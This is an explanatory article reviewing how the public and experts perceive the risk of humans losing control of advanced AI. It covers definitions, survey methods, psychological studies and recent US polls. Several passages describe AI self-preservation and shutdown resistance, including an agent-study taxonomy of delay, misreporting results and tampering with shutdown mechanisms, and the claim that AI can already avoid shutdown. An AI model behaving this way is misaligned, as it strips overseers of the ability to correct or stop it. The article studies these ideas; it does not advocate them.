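# Public and expert perceptions of loss-of-control risk from advanced AI

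## What loss of control means and how opinion about it is measured

In discussions of artificial intelligence, loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems. The concern is about as old as computing. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Lawmakers now write the idea into statutes, and most leading AI companies test their models for abilities that could lead to it. Researchers also study what people think of the danger. The results often look contradictory because researchers have asked different people about different things in different ways.

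### Loss of control and its neighbours

Specialists disagree about where loss of control begins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it more broadly, as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the testing organisation Apollo Research, compared many such definitions and found no agreed one. A US Senate bill, for instance, lists qualifying cases, the first of which is a system behaving contrary to its instructions. Stix and colleagues instead proposed a scale from "deviation", which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, through "bounded" loss of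 control, which does great damage and is hard to contain, to "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction. A poll respondent who hears the words "lose control of AI" may picture any point on that scale.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes loss-of-control scenarios in which people cede control passively as well as those in which AI systems actively undermine it. In a passive case, a government might hand one decision after another to software until no official understands enough to take them back.

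If the operators of an AI system that runs a power grid try to halt it and fail, they have lost control of it. Misuse, by contrast, is harm that people do with AI. When a fraudster clones a grandson's voice to empty a pensioner's bank account, the system does exactly what its user asks. Job loss is also different from loss of control, because managers at a publisher that replaces its translators with software are still in charge and could reverse the decision. Researchers often group fraud and job loss with bias and misinformation as immediate harms, meaning harms that AI already causes or could soon cause. Misuse and loss of control can overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that somebody could deliberately design or instruct a system to undermine human control.

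Two narrower terms describe what an AI system does. Shutdown resistance is behaviour that stops people from switching a system off or makes it harder. Self-preserving behaviour is any action that helps a system keep running or keep its goals, whatever the cause. It includes shutdown resistance, but also actions such as copying itself to a second server when nobody is trying to stop it. Neither term implies that the system has fear or any other feeling. *SurvAIval* (2026), a study of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools), distinguishes between open argument or pleading, delay, covert conduct such as misreporting results, and direct intervention in the shutdown mechanism. It rates severity separately because an agent can object and still comply.

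### Why a system might avoid the off switch

A machine can have a reason to stay on even if it has no survival instinct. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gave the example of a program whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play while it is off, so staying on serves its goal. The same reasoning applies to almost any other simple goal. Gaining resources and keeping the goal itself unchanged also help with most goals. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different final goals may have reason to take the same intermediate steps, including self-preservation.

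*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) presents the idea as a small mathematical model in which a human can press a robot's off switch, but the robot can disable the switch first. A robot that treats its objective as certain has an incentive to disable the switch unless the human is perfectly rational. If the robot is instead uncertain what its objective is worth, it has a reason to leave the switch alone, because whether the human presses it is evidence about what the human values.

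*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) applies the argument only to capable AI systems with a goal that staying active would serve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the condition as an inequality, V(continue) > V(stop), where V is the value of a course of action by the system's own criterion. The inequality can fail, for example because the task is finished or the criterion gives weight to authorised interruption. Even when it holds, the system needs some way to affect the shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a system may have several goals, and that one of them, such as respect for human preferences, may conflict with self-preservation. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds some support for the thesis, because even if an agent's desires are picked at random, rational choice is biased towards preserving them.

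An expert can know the idea of instrumental convergence well and still reject it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with the idea, on a scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". A separate item measured whether they believed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

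### Existential risk and p(doom)

In *Existential Risk*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted a risk as existential if it could make intelligent life from Earth die out too early, or could ruin that life's future drastically and for good. In surveys about AI, the term usually means human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its own future. Loss of control can be less severe, as when operators recover a runaway system after a week of blackouts. An existential catastrophe can also happen without loss of control. For example, terrorists might end humanity with an AI-designed virus even though every AI system involved followed its instructions.

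P(doom), with p for probability, is the informal name for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The figure is less exact than it sounds. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Speakers often leave out the period their estimate covers and what they assume about the response to the risk. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard. They reused a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers but told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Someone who expects governments to step in could give a high number to the Harvard question and a low one to the original without contradiction.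 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has offered such estimates himself, told CNN that anyone who does so "is really just making a wild guess".

### Five things behind "fear of AI"

Surveys on fear of AI measure at least five different things, though news reports often treat them as one. The wordings below are typical of each.

| Measure | Typical question |
|---|---|
| Worry | How worried are you that people could lose control of AI? |
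| Judged likelihood | How likely is this to happen in the next 20 years? |
| Judged severity | If it happened, how bad would it be? |
| Salience | What are the most important problems facing the country? |
| Support for policy | Should the government be able to block the release of a dangerous AI model? |

A person's answers to these questions don't have to rise and fall together. Someone can put the chance of losing control at one in a hundred, call it the worst thing that could happen, not worry about it, name rents and hospitals as the country's main problems, and still want a law to reduce the risk. Psychologists use the term risk perception for worry, likelihood and severity together. Judgments of likelihood and severity diverge from each other most sharply among experts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts consider loss-of-control scenarios implausible,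 while others find them likely enough to deserve attention because the outcome could be so severe.

Salience is the measure that readers most easily confuse with worry. Pollsters measure worry by asking people whether runaway AI worries them, which brings the subject to mind. They measure salience by asking people to name the country's biggest problems, so respondents mention AI only if they think of it themselves and consider it one of the biggest.

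Estimates are also hard to interpret without knowing how confident respondents are in them. A respondent who answers "50%" may have weighed the arguments and found them even, or may have no idea. Kestin and Soares asked people how confident they were in their estimates, on a scale with "pure guess" at the bottom, and asked about global priority in a separate question.

### How the question shapes the answer

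A closed question offers fixed answers, and an open question lets people reply in their own words. Closed questions produce numbers that researchers can compare across countries and years, but only about the options the question includes. The format of a numerical question also affects how precisely it records people's estimates. Kestin and Soares offered seven bands, the lowest of them "under 5%", so a person who thought the risk was one in a million and a person who thought it was one in thirty would tick the same box. They took the question from a survey of AI researchers that let people enter any figure.

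Open questions show what respondents think of when they have no list of answers to choose from. Field asked experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One replied that people wrongly dismiss it as impossible, and another that the pressing danger was unethical corporations, not evil machines. Researchers have to sort such replies into categories before they can count them, and busy respondents skip open questions.

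Many surveys present a statement and ask whether people agree. Some respondents agree with almost anything, out of politeness, haste or a sense that statements in questionnaires are probably true. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. It raises measured concern when the statement is alarming and lowers it when the statement is reassuring. Surveys can guard against this by including both kinds of statement. Field's list contained "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" as well as the claim about self-preservation drives, and a respondent who agreed with both would be hard to place in either camp. It is better to show half the sample a statement and the other half its opposite, or to ask people to choose between two views instead.

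### Who answers

In a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a known population, for example from a list of home addresses. In an opt-in sample, people volunteer, usually by joining an online panel, and the pollster weights the results to match the population. If young men are 6% of the respondents but 12% of the country, each young man's answer counts double. Weighting can correct for age, sex or education, but it cannot directly correct for a trait that nobody recorded, such as enthusiasm for technology. People who answer surveys online may be unusually enthusiastic about technology, which could skew the results on questions about AI.

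The margin of error estimates how far chance in selecting the sample may have shifted a poll result. If a share p of a simple random sample of n people gives some answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For an even split, this is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 people and about 10 with 100, which is why results for small subgroups vary so much. A comparison between two polls of 1,000 has a margin of more than 4 points because both results are subject to chance, so a three-point rise in concern from one year to the next may be due to chance alone. The formula assumes random selection. Pollsters publish similar margins for opt-in samples, but these depend on the assumption that weighting has made the volunteers resemble the wider population. Neither kind of margin accounts for errors caused by badly worded questions.

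The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. Field emailed 1,090 people and estimated a rate of about 10%. A low rate can bias the results if people who reply think differently from those who do not, and Field suspected that experts already interested in AI safety were more likely to respond and sceptics less likely. A higher rate does not ensure a representative sample. Kestin and Soares obtained matching questionnaires from before and after the event from 89 of about 180 people in the room, but everyone there had chosen to attend an evening about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

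### The one-sentence statement of 2023

Several polls use wording from the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy organisation, released on 30 May 2023. In a single sentence, it calls for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority", alongside other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center said it kept the statement short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks.

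The signatories included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, also signed, as did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. Signatories from outside the field included Bill Gates, former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid, and scholars of pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reports that the Center verified signatures by email or personal contact, and that leaders from Meta had not signed. Because the signatories were self-selected, the list shows that eminent researchers held the view but not what share of researchers did.

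The polling company YouGov put the sentence to 1,001 US voters in July 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. A student association put it to 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, and Kestin and Soares used it in 2026. As a survey item, it measures support for making a problem a priority. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can fully agree with it, and so can someone who rarely thinks about AI. It does not mention loss of control, so people who fear AI-designed weapons and people who fear AI escaping human control give the same answer. Where pollsters ask people whether they agree with it, acquiescence (the tendency to agree with any statement offered) probably adds a few points. The sentence is also easy to misread as a claim about the size of the risk. Even the press release's headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", although the sentence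 people signed compares only priorities.

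## Psychological studies of why people fear or dismiss losing control of AI

Polls can show how many people worry about losing control of AI, but not why some people fear it and others dismiss it. Psychologists studied the same question about nuclear power and pesticides decades before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Researchers who study fear of AI have adopted their methods and often their conclusions, although few have checked whether those conclusions hold for AI.

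### Dread and the unknown

The usual method, the psychometric approach, comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic, who described it in *Perception of risk* (1987). Researchers ask people to rate hazards such as handguns, X-rays and nuclear power on many scales, such as old to new or voluntary to involuntary. They then average the ratings for each hazard and check which scales rise and fall together. For instance, hazards rated as uncontrollable are usually rated as catastrophic too. Factor analysis, a statistical technique that combines overlapping scales into a few underlying dimensions, reduces the ratings mainly to two, which Slovic called dread risk and unknown risk.

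A hazard scores high on dread if people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and involuntary. It scores high on unknown if they see it as new, invisible, slow to take effect, and poorly understood by scientists or the people exposed to it. Each hazard can be plotted on these two dimensions. In early research with 30 hazards, lay people rated nuclear power at or near the bad end of every scale, but they saw X-rays, which also involve radiation, as more familiar and more voluntary. Their ratings of dread and of how likely a mishap was to be fatal together predicted almost perfectly how risky they judged a hazard to be.

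The name "loss of control" already describes one end of a dread scale in this scheme. Comparing loss of control of AI with job loss helps place it on the other scales. The nine scales below come from *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025). The entries are deductions from what the two hazards involve, not survey results.

| Scale | People lose control of AI | People lose jobs to AI |
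|---|---|---|
| **Dread** | | |
| Controllable? | No, by definition | Partly: managers and governments can slow or reverse it |
| How many exposed? | Possibly everyone | Many workers |
| Common or terrifying? | Terrifying in severe cases | Common |
| Fatal? | Possibly | Rarely |
| Voluntary? | No | Not for the worker |
| **Unknown** | | |
| Immediate or delayed? | Mostly delayed | Immediate, once the pay stops |
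| New or familiar? | New | Familiar from earlier automation |
| Clear to those exposed? | Hardly | Largely |
| Clear to experts? | They disagree even on the definition | In outline, though not in scale |

Loss of control therefore belongs near nuclear power, high in both dread and mystery, while job loss is moderately dreadful and not very mysterious. This holds only for severe cases, because a respondent who pictures a faulty scheduling system that engineers bring back under control within hours would rate loss of control much lower on dread. The scheme suggests which danger will frighten people more once they think about it, but not which they will consider more likely, or whether they will think about either.

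*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), which analyses data from the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, places AI in general in the same region, describing it as "prototypically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability". This description is a theoretical premise of the study, not a finding.

### How people rate AI

In April 2025, Carbone and colleagues asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, to rate seven digital hazards, including malware, phishing, identity theft and generative AI. Only generative AI scored high on both dread and unknown risk. Yet the same people rated it, along with internet browsing, as the least risky of the seven.

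This fits poorly with Slovic's scheme, in which dread and perceived risk go together. The reason may be that participants read a definition of generative AI as software that produces text, images and video, with ChatGPT and DALL·E as examples. A worker can find such software uncanny and still think that asking it for a cake recipe is safer than having a password stolen. The definition doesn't suggest a system that escapes control, so the ratings are weak evidence of how people see that danger.

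Participants also differed in ways the averages don't show. Carbone and colleagues sorted them into four profiles, ranging from people who found digital threats manageable to people who found them severe and mysterious. The profiles overlap heavily. Their average silhouette score, which measures how cleanly groups separate on a scale from −1 to 1, was only 0.10.

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,100 people in Germany to rate statements about what AI will do within ten years, including that it "can no longer be controlled by humans". Each person rated a random 15 of the 71 statements for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value on six-point scales, which the researchers converted to run from −100 to +100. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), they compared the public's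 answers with those of 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany.

| In ten years, AI … | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: experts | Risk: public | Risk: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18 | −24 | +57 | +44 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | +42 | +31 |
| considers humans as a threat | −12 | −47 | +39 | +23 |
| has its own consciousness | −11 | −52 | +51 | +27 |
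| destroys many jobs | +46 | +57 | +49 | +46 |
| threatens my professional future | −18 | −28 | +15 | −13 |

The public leaned towards thinking that AI would escape human control within ten years, while the experts leaned the other way. The two groups differed much less on how risky that would be. Each person saw only 15 statements, so each expert average is based on about 25 people and chance alone could shift it by about 25 points, compared with about 8 points for the public. The 42-point gap in likelihood is too wide to be explained by chance, but the 13-point gap in risk could be.

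The public rated loss of control as much less likely than the destruction of many jobs. They also rated it as slightly riskier, though that difference could be due to chance, and as clearly worse in overall value (−46 versus −34). This is roughly what one would expect from Slovic's scheme. When the same people chose what the governance of AI should focus on, 45% picked human control and supervision, compared with 13% for transparency.

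Some of the ratings make no sense if taken literally. People rated the personal risk from AI that destroys humanity at +42, well below the +67 they gave AI that supervises their private lives, although being killed is surely worse than being watched. They may have marked down the risk of things they thought would never happen, but likelihood and risk showed no clear relation across the 71 statements as a whole. They may instead have reacted mostly to the tone of each statement. Brauner and colleagues describe the answers as emotional reactions more than considered judgments. They also measured risk with a single question instead of Slovic's many scales, so their results show that people find loss of control risky, but not whether dread or unfamiliarity is the reason.

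*The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (Molan, McCurry and colleagues, 2025), a more detailed instrument from robotics research, uses 12 items to measure overall perceived danger and four components: affective states, physical vulnerability, ominousness and cognitive readiness. It predicted data better than an older measure of perceived safety. Physical vulnerability is more obviously relevant to someone standing next to a robot arm than to someone considering software in a distant data centre, so researchers would have to validate the scale again before using it to study loss of control.

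Open conversations also suggest that few people raise this danger but that those who do dread it. In April 2026, YouGov had an AI interviewer ask 1,184 American volunteers what they would tell the leaders of AI companies. One in five raised long-term existential risk, a theme that included AI escaping human control, while 29% raised work. Existential risk drew the most negative sentiment of all 13 themes, scoring 2.5 out of 10, compared with 3.3 for work. However, the volunteers were not representative of the country, and AI also did much of the analysis.

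### Seeing a mind in the machine

People know self-preservation mainly from creatures with minds, such as a cornered rat that bites or a prisoner who lies to the guards. When an AI system evades a shutdown command, an observer may therefore assume that it, too, wants to live or escape. That observer may then expect the system to hide, lie and retaliate whenever someone tries to shut it down, including in situations that nobody has tested. An observer who sees only a badly chosen goal, as in Omohundro's example of the chess program, can expect a narrower fault that engineers might repair. Attributing a mind to the system also makes shutting it down morally awkward, since doing so starts to look like killing.

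People could also be less afraid of an AI system that seems to have feelings, because they may sympathise with it or trust it to care about them. They may find a clever machine without feelings more frightening. Psychologists distinguish experience, the capacity to feel, from agency, the capacity to plan and act. Shutdown resistance suggests agency at most, but an observer may infer experience as well.

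Few people think current AI systems feel anything. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. They used "subjective experience" to mean perceiving and feeling things from one's own point of view. The median member of the public gave a 5% probability that some AI system already had it, and the median researcher gave 1%. The averages were much higher, at 16% and 12%, because a minority gave high probabilities. The medians rose to 30% and 25% for 2034, and to 60% and 70% for 2100. Opinion may have shifted since the survey, as AI systems have changed a great deal.

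Dreksler and colleagues also came close to measuring the link with fear. In their survey, 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14% disagreed. Among researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. But the item was about hypothetical machines, so the answers do not show whether people who see feelings in today's systems are more afraid of them. It also did not mention shutdown or self-preservation, and people's tendency to agree with survey statements may have raised the share who agreed. The German ratings point in the same direction. The public rated the personal risk from AI with its own consciousness at +51, compared with +39 for AI that considers humans a threat, so the idea of a conscious machine seems to alarm people even when nobody mentions hostility.

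If people fear AI more when they see a mind in it, describing AI in human-like terms might also make them more afraid. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They had 718 Americans read articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read only that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants rated statements about loss of control, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Across both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of the wording. It was inconclusive for language models alone, which are much closer to what people fear.

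This result does not rule out a link between seeing a mind in AI and fearing loss of control. The human-like wording may not have led readers to see a mind, and Hou and colleagues did not check whether it did. A single text may also be too weak to shift ratings of loss of control, since they did not clearly change even in a separate group that read warnings of AI catastrophe.

Dong, Conway and colleagues (2025) study fear and mind perception together in *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, but for AI used in particular fields rather than AI that escapes control. A direct test would measure how much of a mind people see in a system, show them that system resisting shutdown, and check whether people who see more of a mind are more afraid. Neither Dreksler and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues ran such a test, and the link between mind perception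 and fear of losing control remains plausible but unmeasured.

### Why people might dismiss the danger

Some people do not believe that machines can act on their own. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 US adults, 42% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do" and 33% disagreed (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*). Someone who believes this has little reason to fear that a system will disobey. Yet 65% of the same sample thought such systems should bear responsibility for the consequences of their decisions, so some respondents must have agreed with both statements.

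Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want campaigners to build public demand for AI regulation. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that warnings of extinction fail because people avoid thoughts of death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle with dangers outside their own experience. They also point to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. All four ideas come from research in other fields. They cite no studies that test these mechanisms on attitudes to AI, and their own experiment, which compared messages on different themes, did not measure them.

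Their account may also be too broad. The same paper reports that around 60% of people in several polls were concerned about loss of control, so the puzzle may be why concerned people do so little rather than why people are unconcerned. Other people may have thought about the danger and found the arguments weak. The experts Brauner and colleagues surveyed rated loss of control as unlikely, and ignorance of AI is a poor explanation for that.

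The claim about death rests on terror management theory, according to which reminders of death make people cling to their existing beliefs and push the reminder away. The evidence includes laboratory experiments and studies of advertising and of conversations in cancer care. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches the public's attention and then provokes the same defence. They acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion despite its subject. They reply that many people at the time remembered the Second World War and everyone knew of Hiroshima. This supports their claim about personal experience but weakens the one about death, because if viewers could face mass death once it felt real to them, reminders of death do not by themselves make people turn away.

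Exponential growth bias is easier to demonstrate. Something that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years, but someone who extends the first step in a straight line expects it to grow only elevenfold. Even highly educated people who know about the bias make this kind of mistake. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the bias makes scenarios of rapidly self-improving AI feel unrealistic. If that were the main reason for dismissal, lay people should expect less of AI than experts do. The German public did give lower likelihoods than the experts on average across all 71 statements (+13 against +25), but it gave higher ones for loss of control and the destruction of humanity. This comparison is only a rough check, since experts can underestimate growth too.

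The argument about personal reference points starts from research showing that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so people have no personal experience to relate it to. Surveys find that people rate their own risk lower than other people's. In the survey of Americans by Eom and colleagues, 49% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 24% said the same about themselves. The Italian workers thought themselves less exposed to cyber threats than other people of their age and skill, and the IT staff were the most confident. None of these questions was about loss of control. If the Americans had been thinking of extinction, the gap would make little sense, since nobody would be exempt.

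The same gap appears for jobs, which people can easily picture. The German public thought it likely that AI would destroy many jobs (+46) but unlikely that it would threaten their own professional future (−18). Retirees, who made up more than a fifth of the sample, explain some of the difference. People's ordinary optimism about themselves could explain much of the rest, even if they have no special difficulty imagining AI.

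Knowledge of AI may also matter. *Are the robots taking over?* (2024) proposes that people's views depend on how close they are to the technology, how much they know about it, whether they have general or specific uses in mind, and how the media frame it. In Brauner and colleagues' data, people who felt more prepared for AI saw less risk in it. But age, gender and readiness for technology and AI together explained only about 6% of the differences in perceived risk.

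The availability heuristic could lead people to either fear or dismiss loss of control. Nobody can recall a case in which humanity permanently lost control of an AI system, which should make the event seem unlikely. However, vivid films such as *The Terminator*, which almost everybody can recall, can distort judgments of risk just as recent disasters can. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that such films help audiences picture loss of control but also make it seem fictional. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to ask people what examples come to mind and compare the answers with the likelihoods they give. For now, the nearest evidence on AI comes from search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the one-sentence statement of 2023, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in late August 2025, when the press was reporting suicides linked to chatbots.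 The timing fits the heuristic, but searches measure interest in a danger rather than how likely people think it is.

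## What opinion polls find about AI escaping human control

Most Americans tell pollsters they expect AI to escape human control or worry that it could threaten human survival, but few name AI among their top issues. National polls often include just one or two questions about this danger, so each result depends heavily on the wording.

### Will people lose control of AI?

YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 US adults for Yahoo between 23 and 27 October 2025 and asked how likely five predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". Of the respondents, 63% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would become "so intellectually advanced that humans won't be able to control it anymore".

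| AI will … | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Not very likely | Not likely at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 28% | 11% |
| be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 26% | 10% |
| help solve problems such as cancer and climate change | 15% | 45% | 30% | 10% |
| become too advanced for humans to control | 25% | 38% | 27% | 10% |
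| destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 32% | 14% |

Only 53% of respondents thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, so at least one in ten expected AI to escape human control without destroying humanity.

The 63% is hard to take literally because 61% of the same sample thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Since the two figures add up to 124%, at least 24% of the sample must have called both predictions likely, yet an AI system that never surpasses human intelligence could hardly become too intellectually advanced to control. These respondents may have taken "likely" to mean little more than "possible", or they may have agreed with whatever prediction they were shown. Between 53% and 64% of the sample agreed with each of the five predictions, whether hopeful or grim, which also suggests that the format shaped the answers.

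YouGov didn't offer "not sure" as an answer to the predictions, so people without an opinion had to lean one way or the other. In the previous question, which asked whether AI's effect on humanity would be mostly positive or mostly negative, 13% had chosen "not sure". The lack of a deadline probably raised the figures too, because "at some point in the future" covers the next thousand years as well as the next ten. The 25% who chose "very likely" are probably a better guide to how many people firmly expect humans to lose control.

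### Threats to human survival

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was released on 30 September, in a month when the heads of leading AI companies were calling for slower development. It reports that 73% of US adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The sample was 1,202 people, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's report on the poll, *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026).

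Because the question uses the words "could" and "potentially", even someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% can reasonably say they are somewhat concerned. Like the one-sentence statement of 2023, the question also does not distinguish misuse from loss of control.

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports on an online survey of 2,064 US adults that Public First conducted for Politico on 13–15 September. Of those surveyed, 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. News reports rounded the combined 63% up to "about two-thirds". Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

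That headline overstates the data, because people can see a moderate risk without being terrified. "Moderate" also has no fixed meaning. One respondent may use it for a 2% chance of human extinction because the stakes are so high, while another may use it for a 40% chance.

The pollsters' published margins of error aren't comparable either. Public First reports 2.2 points for 2,064 respondents, which matches the formula for a simple random sample. YouGov reports 3.1 points for 1,770 respondents, though the same formula gives only 2.3. YouGov's larger figure probably includes the extra uncertainty that weighting adds, so Public First's poll is likely less precise than its margin suggests.

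Many Americans seem to accept the industry's warnings without trusting the people who issue them. About half of the Politico sample thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone can believe that a company director is sincerely afraid and still not trust that director to act on the fear.

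In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). The match with Quinnipiac's figure is a coincidence. A parent who worries about chatbots and teenagers could say yes to the Reuters/Ipsos question without fearing for human survival.

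Results change much more when a pollster doesn't mention AI. In another survey, YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. Only 41% were very or somewhat concerned, and 45% were not. Among people who had worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned. Since AI is a technology, at least as many people should, in principle, report concern when asked this broader question as when asked about AI.

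Part of the 32-point gap must come from the verbs, because "will cause the end" is a much stronger claim than "could potentially threaten". The polls also took place at different times. The name probably matters too, because "AI" reminds people of films, headlines and the chatbot on their phones, while "a technology" brings nothing particular to mind.

### AI acting alone, or people using AI

Quinnipiac also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans were the greater concern for 52% and AI agents for 33%. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% had no opinion. This is one of the few questions in these polls that separates misuse from something close to loss of control.

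When Americans have to choose between two dangers of AI, a third pick autonomous AI, which puts it second. That third leaves out people who are very worried about both dangers but picked the other one. A majority worry about autonomous AI when they can express more than one worry. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. CBS must have let people express more than one worry, because an even larger share voiced another worry about the models.

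Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took the result to mean that Americans are "much more worried about AI being used by people" to do harm. More people put misuse first, but the question didn't measure how much more it worried them, and some of them may have found the choice close.

People have good reasons to put misuse first. Most adults have heard of scams and faked videos, and they can worry about misuse without believing that a machine can act against its instructions. Eom and colleagues found that many Americans do not believe it can. Other respondents may have pictured both dangers at once, such as a criminal releasing an AI agent that the criminal could not stop, and could reasonably have chosen either.

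### Loss of control as a reason not to build AI

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults. The firm reached them by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that far exceed the best human performance at almost all mental tasks. They then judged whether various risks were good or bad reasons not to develop it.

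Among respondents, 66% called "AI systems becoming impossible to control" a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 66% said the same about the potential extinction of humanity. Another item, the replacement of human decision-making, resembles passive loss of control, and 65% called it a good reason. The public apparently finds a gradual handover as objectionable as a system that breaks free, although researchers and film-makers have depicted the second far more vividly.

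Twenty-three percent called loss of control a *bad* reason not to build superhuman AI, and the same share said so of extinction. Some of them presumably think these things will never happen, or that the benefits justify the risk. Others may have misread the scale. Someone who thinks extinction would be very bad could easily tick "very bad" without noticing that the question was about how good the reason was. If so, the 66% understates how many people find the argument convincing.

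There are also reasons to suspect that it is too high. According to the description respondents were given, many AI researchers believe the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, and critics warn of "extreme risks". The survey was not one-sided, since the description also mentioned "enormous benefits" and respondents were asked about them. But few Americans would have had such a rapid advance in mind without the description. The results show what people think after a short briefing in a campaigning group's survey, and they do not measure how likely people think loss of control is.

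Bryson Gillette also asked how development should proceed, and 64% thought that superhuman AI should either never exist or come only after developers have confirmed that they can control it and make it safe. A permanent ban was the choice of 30%, so about a third of the sample would accept superhuman AI if developers could control it first. Another 16% wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as fast as possible. When asked what would happen, 67% expected somebody to build it, and 23% expected either technical limits or governments to prevent it. Many people must therefore either expect the outcome they oppose or hope that developers will solve the problem of control in time.

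### Refusing shutdown and requiring an off switch

Unlike the questions described so far, one Bryson Gillette item mentioned shutdown, as part of a test of knowledge. Respondents saw a list of abilities and chose whether AI already had each one, would gain it within a certain number of years, or never would. Just under half answered correctly about AI's ability to deceive humans, and even fewer did about its ability to take actions that prevent people from shutting it down.

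In one survey, fewer than half of Americans seem to have known that AI systems could already act to avoid being shut down. Three weeks later, 63% of YouGov's respondents thought that AI would probably escape human control. Most people who fear losing control of AI therefore may not have known about research on shutdown resistance. Their expectation must often have come from elsewhere, such as films or a general sense that technology moves faster than the people in charge of it. Both surveys are more than a year old, and many people may have learned about shutdown resistance since then from news about AI agents.

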